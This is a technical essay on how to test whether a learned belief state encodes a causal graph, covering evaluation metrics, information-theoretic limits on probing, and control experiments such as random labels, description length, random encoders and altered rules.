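Papers differ in how they count reversed arrows when computing structural Hamming distance (SHD). *FoundCause* (2026) counts a reversal as one error. *Sample Complexity of Causal Identification with Temporal Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a reversal as one edit, but its formula counts it as two because it sums mismatched entries in the adjacency matrix. *CausalArena* (2026) divides SHD by the number of off-diagonal entries. If a reversal counts as two, the result equals one minus the edge accuracy over those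 entries.

Comparisons between decoders and conventional methods also need care because many conventional methods output a graph without probabilities, so they have no ranking to score. *CausalArena* leaves their ROC AUC blank, while *FoundCause* calculates it from the yes-or-no matrix. The second approach favours methods that output probabilities, because only they can get credit for ranking some arrows as more likely than others.

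Among these scores, only log loss depends on the actual probabilities. A decoder that gives every real arrow 51% and every absent one 49% has perfect edge accuracy and ROC AUC, but its log loss is nearly one bit per arrow, almost as bad as guessing. For a decoder that writes the matrix entry by entry, the losses on the entries add up to the loss on the whole graph, provided each prediction is conditioned on the correct earlier entries (teacher forcing). Teacher forcing is therefore appropriate for measuring log loss, although it would inflate edge accuracy.

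### From log loss to bits of information

Log loss also gives a lower limit on how much information the belief state contains about the graph. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derived this limit for probes of language models, and it carries over directly. Write G for the graph and h for the belief state. Their mutual information is:

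I(G; h) = H(G) − H(G | h)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty left after seeing the belief state, H(G | h), is unknown, but the decoder's average log loss L can't be lower. The loss equals H(G | h) plus a penalty for any difference between the decoder's probabilities and the true posterior given h, and this penalty is never negative. Therefore:

I(G; h) ≥ H(G) − L

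If a graph has ten possible arrows, each independently as likely to be present as absent, H(G) is 10 bits. A decoder that gives its preferred answer a probability of 90% on every entry and is right 90% of the time is calibrated. Its average loss per entry is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, which adds up to 4.7 bits for the graph. The belief state must therefore contain at least 5.3 of the 10 bits.

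The same accuracy can correspond to more information. If the decoder assigns 100% probability to the correct answer for five arrows and is 80% accurate on the other five, its edge accuracy is still 90%, but its loss falls to 3.6 bits and the limit rises to 6.4. Overconfidence lowers the limit. A decoder that assigns 99% probability to each answer but is right 90% of the time has a loss of 6.8 bits, which reduces the limit to 3.2. Researchers can correct this by adjusting the decoder's confidence to match its accuracy on a separate set of graphs, which restores the limit to 5.3 bits.

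The calculation for the 2020 study requires guesswork. If Ke and colleagues scored ten independent entries and arrows were present 40% of the time, the graph had 9.7 bits of entropy, and 90% accuracy implies that the belief state held at least 5 bits of information about it. That is about half the information needed to specify the graph, even though the rescaled accuracy was 0.75.

The limit holds only if H(G) is correct. Researchers who generate their own graphs can usually calculate it. Substituting the log loss of a zero-belief decoder is riskier, because a poorly trained decoder has a higher loss than H(G) and makes the belief state look more informative than it is. Pimentel and colleagues note that their own comparisons have the same problem, since a difference between two estimated losses can err in either direction.

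A belief state calculated from the records also can't contain more information about the graph than the records do, and that limit can be calculated from the exact posterior's log loss. If the exact posterior had a loss of 2 bits in the ten-arrow example, the records would contain 8 bits, and a decoder that established 5.3 bits would have accounted for about two-thirds of that information.

The lower limit holds for any decoder, including one restricted to weighted sums, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out for linear probes. A better decoder gives a tighter limit, so Pimentel and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to measure information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex.

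## Does the decoder read the graph or work it out?

An encoder that only copied the records into a list would keep everything they reveal about the graph. A decoder that had learned causal discovery (inferring a causal graph from data) could then recover the graph from the list and score well on new systems, even though the encoder had done no causal inference. A stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the graph labels from influencing the encoder's training. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes the same problem for probes in general. Researchers train a probe directly on the property of interest, so its accuracy depends on both what the network encodes and what the probe has learned to do.

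Decoders can do causal discovery themselves. The supervised model in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke and colleagues) outperformed leading causal discovery methods on both synthetic and naturalistic systems. *Arrow* (Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer on synthetic datasets to predict which variables are connected and how they are ordered. The transformer matches or outperforms existing methods on synthetic, semi-synthetic and real datasets. *FoundCause* gives its edge decoder statistics on how each pair of variables is related, and a very simple encoder could produce such statistics.

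### Processing cannot add information

Let G be the graph, D the records and h the belief state that the encoder computes from D. The data processing inequality states that

I(G; h) ≤ I(G; D)

In words, the belief state can't hold more information about the graph than the records did. The proof is short. Since h is computed from D, anyone who has D learns nothing more from h. The information in D therefore splits into two parts:

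I(G; D) = I(G; h) + I(G; D | h)

The last term is the information about the graph that the encoder lost, and it can't be negative.

Training the encoder doesn't remove this limit. Its weights are learned from earlier systems, and the program draws each new graph independently of those systems. The weights can reflect what graphs are usually like and how to interpret records, but they hold no information about this particular graph.

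If the encoder gives every dataset a different vector, it loses no information and the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues used this to show that vectors from the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, assuming that no two words in context share a vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a similar property for transformers that process text from left to right. Under mild conditions, two different inputs have zero probability of producing the same final vector. They also found no such collision in billions of comparisons across six language models.

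The proof covers untrained transformers as well as trained ones. If an encoder of this kind received causal records as a sequence of tokens, its final vector would in principle contain everything in the records even before training. The total information in that vector therefore can't show what the encoder has learned. It also doesn't make the records easy to recover. The algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructs the exact input, but it needs the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the final vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

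### A memory that holds only counts

For example, an experimenter sets a binary variable X to 1 in 50 trials and to 0 in 50 others, and records a second variable, Y. The memory keeps only the totals: Y was 1 in 45 of the 50 trials with X set to 1, and in 5 of the 50 trials with X set to 0.

The decoder subtracts one rate from the other, 45/50 − 5/50 = 0.8, and reports an arrow X→Y if the difference is above 0.3. If X had no effect and Y were a fair coin toss, the rates would differ by more than 0.3 in fewer than one in 500 experiments. The decoder is therefore very accurate, even though the memory contains only a tally of outcomes and no graph.

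For this purpose the tally is as good as the full records. In *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data*, Cooper and Yoo (2013) derived a formula for the probability of a dataset under any given causal graph. It applies to discrete variables with no hidden causes or missing values, and assumes a standard type of prior. The only data it needs are counts of how often each variable took each value for each combination of its causes' values. A variable's own counts leave out trials in which the experimenter set it. With uniform priors, the results in the example are about 9 × 10¹⁴ times as probable with the arrow X→Y as without it.

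Three memories could therefore hold the same information about the graph and leave the decoder with very different amounts of work:

| Memory | Contents in the example | Work left for the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 100 pairs of values | Sort by X, count, subtract, apply a threshold |
| Counts | 45 of 50 and 5 of 50 | Subtract, apply a threshold |
| Exact posterior | Probability of X→Y, almost 1 | Check whether it is above one half |

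Restricting the decoder to weighted sums doesn't fully solve the problem, because subtraction is a weighted sum, so a linear probe could still find this arrow from the counts. If X lowers Y in some systems and raises it in others, the decoder needs the absolute difference. A weighted sum can't compute that, but a network with two hidden units can, using one unit for positive differences and one for negative.

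### Belief states built by addition

The 2020 study by Ke and colleagues is open to this objection because its belief state is a running total of the encoder's outputs. With five binary variables and one intervention per record, only 160 records are possible (5 intervention targets × 32 combinations of values). If the encoder's output had a slot for each possible record, with a 1 for the current record and 0 elsewhere, the running total would be a complete table of how many times each record had occurred.

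The actual vectors had 64 numbers, but a shorter vector doesn't have to lose information. Suppose each of the 160 records gets its own random vector of 64 numbers. Two different tallies could give the same total only if the vectors satisfied an exact equation with whole-number coefficients, which has probability zero. In exact arithmetic, the total would identify the tally, although the tally might be very hard to decode.

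An encoder could also store something simpler, such as 20 numbers, one for each ordered pair of variables, giving the difference that setting the first variable makes to the second. Applying a threshold to these numbers would recover much of the graph. But in a chain X₁→X₂→X₃, setting X₁ also changes X₃, so the decoder would add a false arrow from X₁ to X₃. To avoid this, it would have to work out which effects are indirect.

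One result from 2020 suggests that the decoder could not easily have worked out the graph alone. The LSTM baseline, trained on the true graphs, stayed at about 70%, so not every network could easily learn causal discovery from labels. But the baseline also had to learn to combine records, which the running total does automatically. A decoder given a plain table of counts would have had an easier task and might have scored close to 90%. The rise in accuracy within each episode doesn't settle the question either, because a table of counts also becomes more informative as records come in.

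### Maps decoded from belief states

Gregor and colleagues had faced the same ambiguity a year earlier, when they decoded maps from belief states. Their main test environment, Random City, was a flat 3D world with a random number of coloured boxes as buildings. A scripted agent walked between random locations, without rewards or reinforcement learning. A recurrent network turned its first-person views and actions into a belief state. A second recurrent network started from that state and had to predict future views, given only the agent's next actions.

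Separate decoders used the belief state to predict the agent's position and orientation and to draw a top-down map of the city. Training these decoders did not change the belief state. In successful runs, each building appeared on the decoded map when it came into view and stayed there after the agent turned away.

Gregor and colleagues compared three types of predictive model. A deterministic model predicted a single future view, a generative model predicted a distribution over possible views, and a contrastive model learned to distinguish the right moment from others. They also varied how far ahead the network had to predict, from 1 to 12 steps.

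Longer predictions made both position and map easier to decode for all three types of training, up to a certain length, probably because a view many steps ahead depends more on the city's layout than the next view does. The contrastive model gave the best position decoding but poor maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that knowing the exact location helps distinguish one moment from another, and that cities in a varied environment are easy to tell apart without a map. The generative model gave the best maps and gained the most from longer predictions.

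The mean squared error of the map was about 160 for a contrastive model that predicted one step ahead, and about 117 for a generative model that had extra memory and predicted twelve steps ahead. The models differ in three ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

The comparisons between types of training are better evidence about the belief state than any single map. The scripted agent behaved the same way under each type, so a better map has to come from a difference in the belief state, not the agent's route. But the better belief state might have contained a map, or just more detail from past views that the decoder then assembled into one. A map decoder trained on the views themselves would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but Gregor and colleagues don't report one.

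Their comparison of memories shows the opposite problem, in which the decoder probably failed to extract information that was there. One memory stored a new vector at every step, never overwrote anything, and had room for 1,350 vectors of 200 numbers each. The other, a Kanerva memory, had 32 rows of 512 numbers and merged each new observation into what it already held. The first memory was about 16 times as large, but the second gave much better maps.

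The map decoder received only the results of a few look-ups, not all the stored vectors, so the poor maps may have come from the method of analysis. Those maps led Gregor and colleagues to propose that a belief state should be compact and easy to access.

That definition excludes the encoder that only copies records. But whether something is easy to access depends on the decoder. A decoder that could search all 1,350 slots might have drawn good maps from the same memory.

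Decoding also became less reliable when the agent learned from rewards at the same time, and the map error varied a lot during training. Gregor and colleagues suggest that the belief state's way of representing the map may have kept changing faster than the decoder could adapt. Training the decoder after the encoder has finished learning would avoid this.

### The argument for the strongest decoder

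The objection assumes a difference between a decoder that reads the graph from the belief state and one that has learned to work it out. Pimentel and colleagues rejected this distinction in 2020, arguing that if the purpose of probing is to measure information, a representation encodes a property exactly to the extent that some probe can predict the property from it. On this view, a decoder that does causal discovery on a table of counts correctly shows that the counts contain information about the graph, and a weaker decoder would only underestimate how much.

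The argument is valid, but it makes the test much less interesting. Pimentel and colleagues recognized that their result about BERT awkwardly implies that a perfect probe reveals something about language but nothing about the representation. Similarly, a perfect graph decoder would reach the ceiling set by the records with any encoder that loses no information. Its score would reflect the causal systems and would be the same for a trained encoder, an untrained one and a list.

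Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also showed how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's vectors identify the word, so in theory they can't contain less information about its part of speech than fastText's. For each estimate, the team trained 50 neural networks and kept the best, but BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it appeared to contain 4.2% less information. They attributed the negative results to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data. So even their strongest probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract, and the team recommended that future work focus on ease of extraction.

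*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) took up that recommendation. It measures how much a representation improves the predictions of a learner that has a limited number of labelled examples. Under this measure, processing can add information, because a better representation lets the learner succeed with fewer examples. A representation can also make predictions worse. With very few examples, a learner that used BERT's vectors did worse than one that ignored them, because it overfitted. As the number of examples grows, a sufficiently flexible learner comes to extract all the information, and a convenient representation loses its advantage.

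This suggests plotting a graph decoder's log loss against the number of labelled graphs it was trained on. If the belief state represents each arrow in a simple way, a few hundred graphs might be enough to train the decoder. A decoder given the raw records instead would first have to learn causal discovery.

### Information within a decoder's reach

A second approach limits what the decoder can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family of predictors, V. For a graph and a belief state, their definition is:

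I_V(h → G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G | h)

Here H_V(G | h) is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the family can reach with the belief state, and H_V(G) is the lowest without it. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if the family includes every possible decoder, but it can be much lower for a smaller family.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains the same information as the original text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decryption creates usable information, so this measure doesn't obey the data processing inequality, as mutual information does.

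The same thing can happen with the counts. Suppose half of all systems have the arrow X→Y, and X raises Y in half of those and lowers it in the rest. Without the arrow, Y is a coin toss. The average counts are then 25 of 50 for both settings of X, with or without the arrow. A decoder that passes a weighted sum of the counts through a sigmoid can't get a lower log loss than it would by always guessing 50%, so the counts have zero bits of usable information for it. If the encoder instead stores the absolute difference between the two counts, the same decoder gets almost the full bit. The encoder has computed something the decoder couldn't, without adding information in the ordinary sense.

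In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from their rules without human examples. In classical terms it learned almost nothing, because the short rules and training algorithm determine the result. Yet its weights contain strategies that nobody could easily derive from the rules. Finzi and colleagues resolve this paradox by measuring what an observer with limited computation can learn. Similarly, the records may determine a causal graph, but someone still has to infer it.

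Usable information has a weakness as a measure because the result depends on the family of decoders. A linear family can miss structure that the network represents nonlinearly, and Jin and Rinard note evidence that language models represent some complex concepts this way. With a large family, the original objection returns, since the decoder may work out the graph itself.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose a less arbitrary choice, which is to give the probe the same architecture as the part of the network that receives the representation. The probe then measures what that part could extract. They tested this on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical tree. A probe built like an attention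 head extracted up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT but could not do the same with an untrained model, a difference that measuring total information would miss. This result shows what the heads could use, but not whether they use it.

In the map study, the matching decoder would resemble the network that predicts future views from the belief state. The principle doesn't help in choosing a decoder for the 2020 graph study because, as described, that study had no predictive component that received the belief state.

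### A difference of degree

These arguments support a third view, that reading and computing differ only in degree. Even checking whether a stored probability exceeds one half is a computation. The graph does not suddenly appear at any row of the table of memories above; the decoder has less to compute with each step the encoder takes over.

A decoder can also fail when the encoder has worked out the whole graph. The encoder could store the graph in encrypted form, for example, and most decoders would be unable to read it. A graph decoder's score is therefore more direct evidence of how accessible the graph is than of whether the encoder or the decoder inferred it.

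Even without a sharp line between reading the graph and working it out, we can compare how much work the decoder must do from the belief state with how much it must do from the raw records. Suppose a decoder needs 1,000 labelled graphs to reach 90% accuracy from the belief state and 100,000 to reach it from the records. The encoder has then made the graph much easier to find. If the decoder needs 100,000 in both cases, its 90% accuracy is no sign that the encoder helped. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies a similar idea to usable information, by measuring what a representation adds for a decoder that already has a baseline.

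By this standard, a table of counts deserves some credit, since counting is part of causal discovery. A belief state would deserve much more if the indirect effects were already removed and a small decoder could read the direct arrows from it.

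## Which controls separate the representation from the decoder?

Each control repeats the graph-decoder test with one part changed, such as the belief state, the encoder or the labels. Each rules out a different explanation for a high score, so no single control can show how much of the causal discovery the encoder has done.

### Zero belief and shuffled belief states

Ke and colleagues used the zero-belief control to check that the decoder was not producing the graph by itself. The control shows only that the decoder needs its input, because no decoder can recover a particular graph without information about it. If the belief state is only a table of counts and the decoder does all the causal discovery, removing the table drops the score to the floor. Removing a finished graph that the decoder only reads off drops the score just as far. The control is still useful for measuring the floor.

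Replacing the belief state with zeros gives the decoder an input unlike any real belief state, so researchers can instead pair each graph with a real belief state from another episode. If the decoder trains on these mismatched pairs, it learns to ignore the belief state and scores about the same as with zeros. If it trains on correct pairs and gets the wrong belief states only in the final test, it should score lower, because it outputs some other episode's graph. For example, if each possible arrow is present 30% of the time, a decoder that ignores the belief state can get 70% of the entries right by leaving out every arrow, but the graph from another episode matches only 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²).

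*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on mismatched pairs, shuffling each sequence's labels as a block. Their accuracy stayed at the baseline. On a task about odd and even counts, that baseline was 50%, while the real probes were almost always right. A control for graph decoding should also shuffle whole episodes, because all the belief states in an episode share a graph.

Swapping belief states only between graphs with the same number of arrows is a finer test, because a decoder that had extracted only the number of arrows would score the same after the swap.

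Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, made a similar comparison by replacing the true graph with a scrambled version or with another task's graph. They studied a language model that handles customer-service requests by calling external functions. Their graph has an arrow wherever the output of one call supplies an input to a later call. The graph they decoded from the model's activations typically differed from the true graph by one arrow and from the scrambled version by two. Using another task's graph made much less difference than scrambling, because the tasks follow similar patterns.

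### Raw data

The raw-data control trains a decoder of similar size on the observations themselves. If this decoder scores lower than the belief-state decoder, or needs more labelled graphs, either the encoder has done some of the computation needed to recover the graph or the raw-data decoder is badly designed.

In the 2020 study, whether the belief state does better than a raw-data decoder depends on the design of that decoder. The LSTM baseline and the full model without the stop-gradient both amount to raw-data decoders, because the graph labels trained the whole network. Decoding from the belief state scored 90%, well above the LSTM baseline's 70% but below the 95% of the full model without the stop-gradient.

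The control is therefore only as good as the best raw-data decoder researchers have tried. One raw-data decoder should receive a plain table of counts, and a classical causal discovery method can provide another comparison. *Excess Separability* (2026) tests whether a language model has seen benchmark questions before. It similarly requires a comparison with the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

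Sun and Kazakov built a surface decoder from 36 features, including word overlap, function names and call order. It reached a ROC AUC of 0.830, compared with 0.869 for a linear probe on the model's activations. But they defined the graph's arrows by shared text, requiring at least four consecutive characters from one call's output to appear in the later call's input. A program that applied this rule to the raw text would find every arrow. The gap of 0.039 therefore shows that the graph is easier to decode from the activations than from these 36 features, but not that it is easier to decode from the activations than from the raw text.

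### Random labels and selectivity

A decoder with enough capacity might memorize the label for each input. To measure this capacity, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes labels with no linguistic meaning. For a control task on parts of speech, they assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same in every context. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that did not occur in training, so the highest possible score depends on how many of the words it is tested on also occurred in training.

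Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that represents each word in context. They also had probes predict which word each word depends on grammatically. The control for this task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word, and every occurrence of the word kept the same assignment.

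| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the two probes look equally good until the random labels reveal how much more the larger one can memorize.

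In graph decoding, inputs may not recur between training and test as words do. If every episode has a new graph and a random adjacency matrix as its label, nothing the decoder memorizes in training helps in the test, so even a very large decoder scores at chance. Sun and Kazakov shuffled their labels 500 times and got an average ROC AUC of 0.49, never higher than 0.57. This makes it very unlikely that the real score was due to luck, but it doesn't measure how much the probe could memorize. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) also assumes that arbitrary labels do not generalize, so a probe trained on its shuffled labels should score at chance on new examples.

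To measure a probe's capacity, researchers have to attach the random labels to something that repeats. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for activations recorded while a language model wrote out its reasoning. Their probe predicted whether copying an activation into a run without written reasoning would produce the right answer. Positions in the text repeated, although activations did not, and copying succeeded more often for activations from some positions than from others. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels within each position. In one model, the real probes had an average ROC AUC of 0.84, while the controls had 0.62 and 0.55.

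A small causal system allows few graphs, so the same ones recur. Five variables in a fixed order, for example, allow 1,024. Researchers could therefore assign each graph a random partner, with no two graphs sharing one, and train the decoder to output the partner's adjacency matrix. The belief state contains exactly as much information about the partner as about the real graph, because each determines the other. If the decoder does much better on the real graphs, it is not relying on a look-up table of whole graphs.

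In larger systems, whole graphs rarely repeat, but sets of direct causes do. If five variables can appear in any causal order, each has 16 possible sets of direct causes. Researchers could draw a random replacement for each variable's possible sets, with arrows about as common as in the real graphs, and keep the replacements fixed in training and testing. The decoder would have to memorize 80 replacements for five variables and 5,120 for ten. The control matrices could contain cycles, but that is acceptable if the score counts each entry separately. Hewitt and Liang's random grammatical links did not always form valid trees either.

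This control should distinguish small decoders from large ones. Suppose the belief state has a separate direction for each real arrow and all 16 replacements are equally likely. Each control entry is then a random yes-or-no function of four real arrows. A weighted sum with a threshold can compute only 1,882 of the 65,536 such functions, but a decoder with 16 hidden units can compute any of them.

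High selectivity makes memorization an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the representation already held the causal graph or the decoder inferred it. A decoder that had learned to infer graphs from counts would also do well on real graphs and badly on random replacements.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found evidence against Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe could be responsible for success on random labels. They tested a method that trains a set of vectors to place before the text, so that the language model GPT-2 itself outputs the label. On random part-of-speech labels, this method's accuracy was 74.5% with trained GPT-2 but only 7.7% when GPT-2 had random weights. The accuracy of an ordinary probe with hidden layers also fell, from 69.6% to 45.7%. The trained representation had evidently made even random labels easier to learn.

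The prompting method had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 and 40.8 for two ordinary probes. But on the untrained network, it learned the real task least well of the three, which suggests that the method itself contributed the least.

The same problem would affect graph decoding. A belief state that clearly identifies the graph also makes it easier for the decoder to look up the random graph paired with it, so a better encoder could have lower selectivity. Selectivity is more useful for comparing decoders on one belief state than for comparing belief states.

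### Decoders of increasing size

Researchers can also train a series of decoders, from a weighted sum to a deep network, on both the belief state and the raw records. If the weighted sum scores nearly as well as the best decoder, the graph is easy to access. If only large decoders succeed, and they do equally well on the raw records, the decoder is probably doing most of the causal discovery.

Hewitt and Liang found that adding a hidden layer to a part-of-speech probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real labels and 21.6 points on random ones. Making the hidden layer much smaller raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real labels by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help, although researchers often used it to limit probes.

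Sun and Kazakov replaced their linear probe with a network that had two hidden layers, and the ROC AUC barely changed, from 0.869 to 0.866. This is consistent with the graph being represented linearly. But they had only 1,129 pairs of calls to train and test a probe with 10,240 inputs, and that may have been too few pairs for the larger network to learn a nonlinear relationship. Researchers who simulate causal systems can generate far more examples and make this comparison properly.

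### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a probe's performance and the effort needed to reach it in one number. For graph decoding, imagine a sender who knows the belief states and the true graphs, and a receiver who knows only the belief states. The sender transmits the graphs in blocks:

1. The first block goes uncompressed.
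2. Both sides train the same decoder on the graphs sent so far.
3. The sender uses the decoder's predictions to compress the next block, so each graph costs as many bits as the decoder's log loss on it.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every graph.

The total number of bits is the online code length. A decoder that needs many labelled graphs before it predicts well produces a long code, even if it eventually becomes very accurate.

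In an example with 1,600 graphs, each graph has ten possible arrows that are as likely to be present as absent. An uncompressed graph costs 10 bits. With invented losses, the codes for two decoders might be:

| Graphs already sent | Graphs in next block | Bits per graph, belief state | Bits per graph, raw records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 6 | 9.8 |
| 200 | 200 | 5 | 9 |
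| 400 | 400 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| 800 | 800 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| **Total bits** | | **8,280** | **11,180** |

Suppose that after training on all 1,600 graphs, both decoders have a loss of 4.7 bits per graph, which is the loss of a calibrated decoder with 90% edge accuracy. The code from the raw records is still 2,900 bits longer. Voita and Titov subtract the final decoder's loss on the whole dataset from the code length and attribute the remaining bits to the decoder. Here that loss is 7,520 bits, which leaves 760 bits for the decoder with the belief state and 3,660 for the one with the raw records.

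In their experiments, code length distinguished real from random labels when accuracy did not. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe scored 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random part-of-speech labels and 93.7% on the real ones. Encoding the random labels took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs for this layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, while code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

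The number of labelled graphs affects the comparison. With a million simulated graphs, a few thousand bits for the decoder would be negligible in a total of nearly five million. Researchers should therefore report the loss after each block, or at least compare codes for a modest number of graphs. The code could also be short if the belief state held a good table of counts rather than a finished graph.

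### Random encoders

In the random-encoder control, researchers train a new decoder on the output of an untrained encoder that has the original encoder's architecture but random weights. This tests whether the architecture and the decoder could produce the score without anything the original encoder learned from prediction. The control also works for an encoder someone else trained, such as TabPFN, a pretrained model of tables, if its architecture is public.

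A probe can score almost as well on a random encoder as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. Code length separates trained encoders from random ones more clearly. When Voita and Titov probed for types of grammatical dependency, accuracy was 94.0% with trained ELMo and 90.3% with a version whose upper layers were random, but the online code was 74 kilobits for the trained model and 106 for the random one.

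A probe can also score lower with a random encoder than with no encoder. Sun and Kazakov's probe had a ROC AUC of 0.79 when it received only the order and number of the calls. Adding activations from an untrained copy of the language model lowered this to 0.74. The untrained activations probably still contained the input, as Nikolaou and colleagues' proof suggests, but the probe may have overfitted to them because it had so few examples. A low score for a random encoder therefore shows that training made the graph more accessible, but it doesn't show that the untrained network had lost the information.

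*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why untrained networks can do so well. A wide layer of random nonlinear units computes many different functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth target. In the paper's simulation, two numbers determined the network's entire input, and a linear probe could recover both almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units.

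Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse, measuring the share of the variance in a representation that a linear regression on the two underlying numbers can explain. With 1,024 units, this "reverse predictivity" was 0.99 for a network trained to recover the two numbers with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for an untrained network. The linear probe could not distinguish these networks because all three contained the two numbers. But most of the variation in the untrained network came from nonlinear functions of those numbers, which the probe did not use.

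The contrast was smaller in real image models. In the vision model DINOv3, the positions of objects in artificial scenes explained 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. On two other image collections, the untrained copies had higher reverse predictivity, even though the factors were easier to decode from the pretrained model. The untrained copies' activations varied along only a few directions, so it was easier for the factors to explain a large share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend dividing reverse predictivity by the largest share of the variance that the same number of directions could explain.

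For a graph decoder, researchers would use regression to predict the belief state from the entries of the adjacency matrix. A poor fit would be hard to interpret, because a good belief state should also represent the mechanisms and the remaining uncertainty. The regression would also miss a graph that the belief state represents nonlinearly.

A high result also would not show that the encoder had inferred the graph. In the example with 50 trials at each setting of X, imagine that half of the systems have the arrow X→Y. With the arrow, the rate of Y is 90% when X is 1 and 10% when X is 0. Without it, the rate is 50% at both settings. The presence of the arrow then explains about 92% of the variance in the two counts, even though the memory has only counted outcomes. If X instead lowers the rate of Y in half of the systems with the arrow, the arrow's presence explains none of the variance.

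### Graphs never seen in training

Testing on new graphs rules out a decoder that has memorized which belief states go with which graphs. As Dasgupta and colleagues recognized, researchers also have to hold back relabelled copies of the test graphs. The 29,281 graphs on five variables form 302 structures when relabelled copies are counted as one, so a test could reserve about 30 structures and train on the rest.

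Researchers also need to keep each episode entirely in the training set or the test set. An episode's belief states after 50 and 51 records are usually very similar and always belong to the same graph. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the decoder can succeed by matching them. Sun and Kazakov prevented this by testing each of their 105 runs with a probe trained only on the other 104.

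A decoder that does all the causal discovery would still pass this test, and one that assembles new graphs from familiar sets of direct causes might pass too. A harder test would exclude some of these sets from training, for example by training only on graphs in which no variable has three direct causes and testing on graphs in which one does.

### Altered rules

Jin and Rinard developed latent causal probing to separate what a network has learned from what the probe contributes. They trained a language model on a million short programs that move a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each training example contained the program and the initial and final states of the grid, but not the states in between. Probes then had to use the model's activations to recover the robot's position and direction after each action, and whether it was facing a rock.

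The rules of the grid world affect a probe's accuracy in three ways: through the text that trained the language model, through the labels that trained the probe, and through the labels in the final test. Only the effect through the text depends on what the language model learned. Write acc(M, M′) for the accuracy when the language model is trained under rules M, and the probe is trained and tested under rules M′. The contribution of the language model's training is

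acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring this directly requires a second language model trained under the altered rules. Jin and Rinard avoid that expense by measuring

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

which requires only a second probe. In their altered world, the command to turn right makes the robot turn left, the command to turn left makes it move, and the command to move makes it turn right. If the activations were only a stored copy of the program, a probe could learn to apply either set of rules equally well, and the difference would be zero.

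This shortcut works under two conditions:

- acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M), so the altered task is no harder than the real one.
- acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), so the mismatch in the shortcut costs no more accuracy than the mismatch in the direct measurement.

If the measured difference is positive, then acc(M, M) > acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), so the language model's contribution is also positive. The first condition ensures that the same holds if M and M′ are swapped.

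For states after 6 to 10 actions, which the language model had seen as final states in training, the largest probe was right about 51% of the time, about 15 points more than with the altered rules. For earlier and later states, it was right about 58% of the time, but this was only about 7 points more than with the altered rules. The language model's measured contribution was therefore smaller for the states with higher raw accuracy. Both differences were clearly above zero, which is good evidence that the model had learned something about the intermediate states.

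The result depends on which rules are altered. When Jin and Rinard only swapped left and right turns, the difference was about zero. The altered states were mostly mirror images of the real ones, so what the model had learned about one set was just as useful for predicting the other. They argue that one positive result under valid altered rules is enough to show a contribution, but that a zero is not evidence against it.

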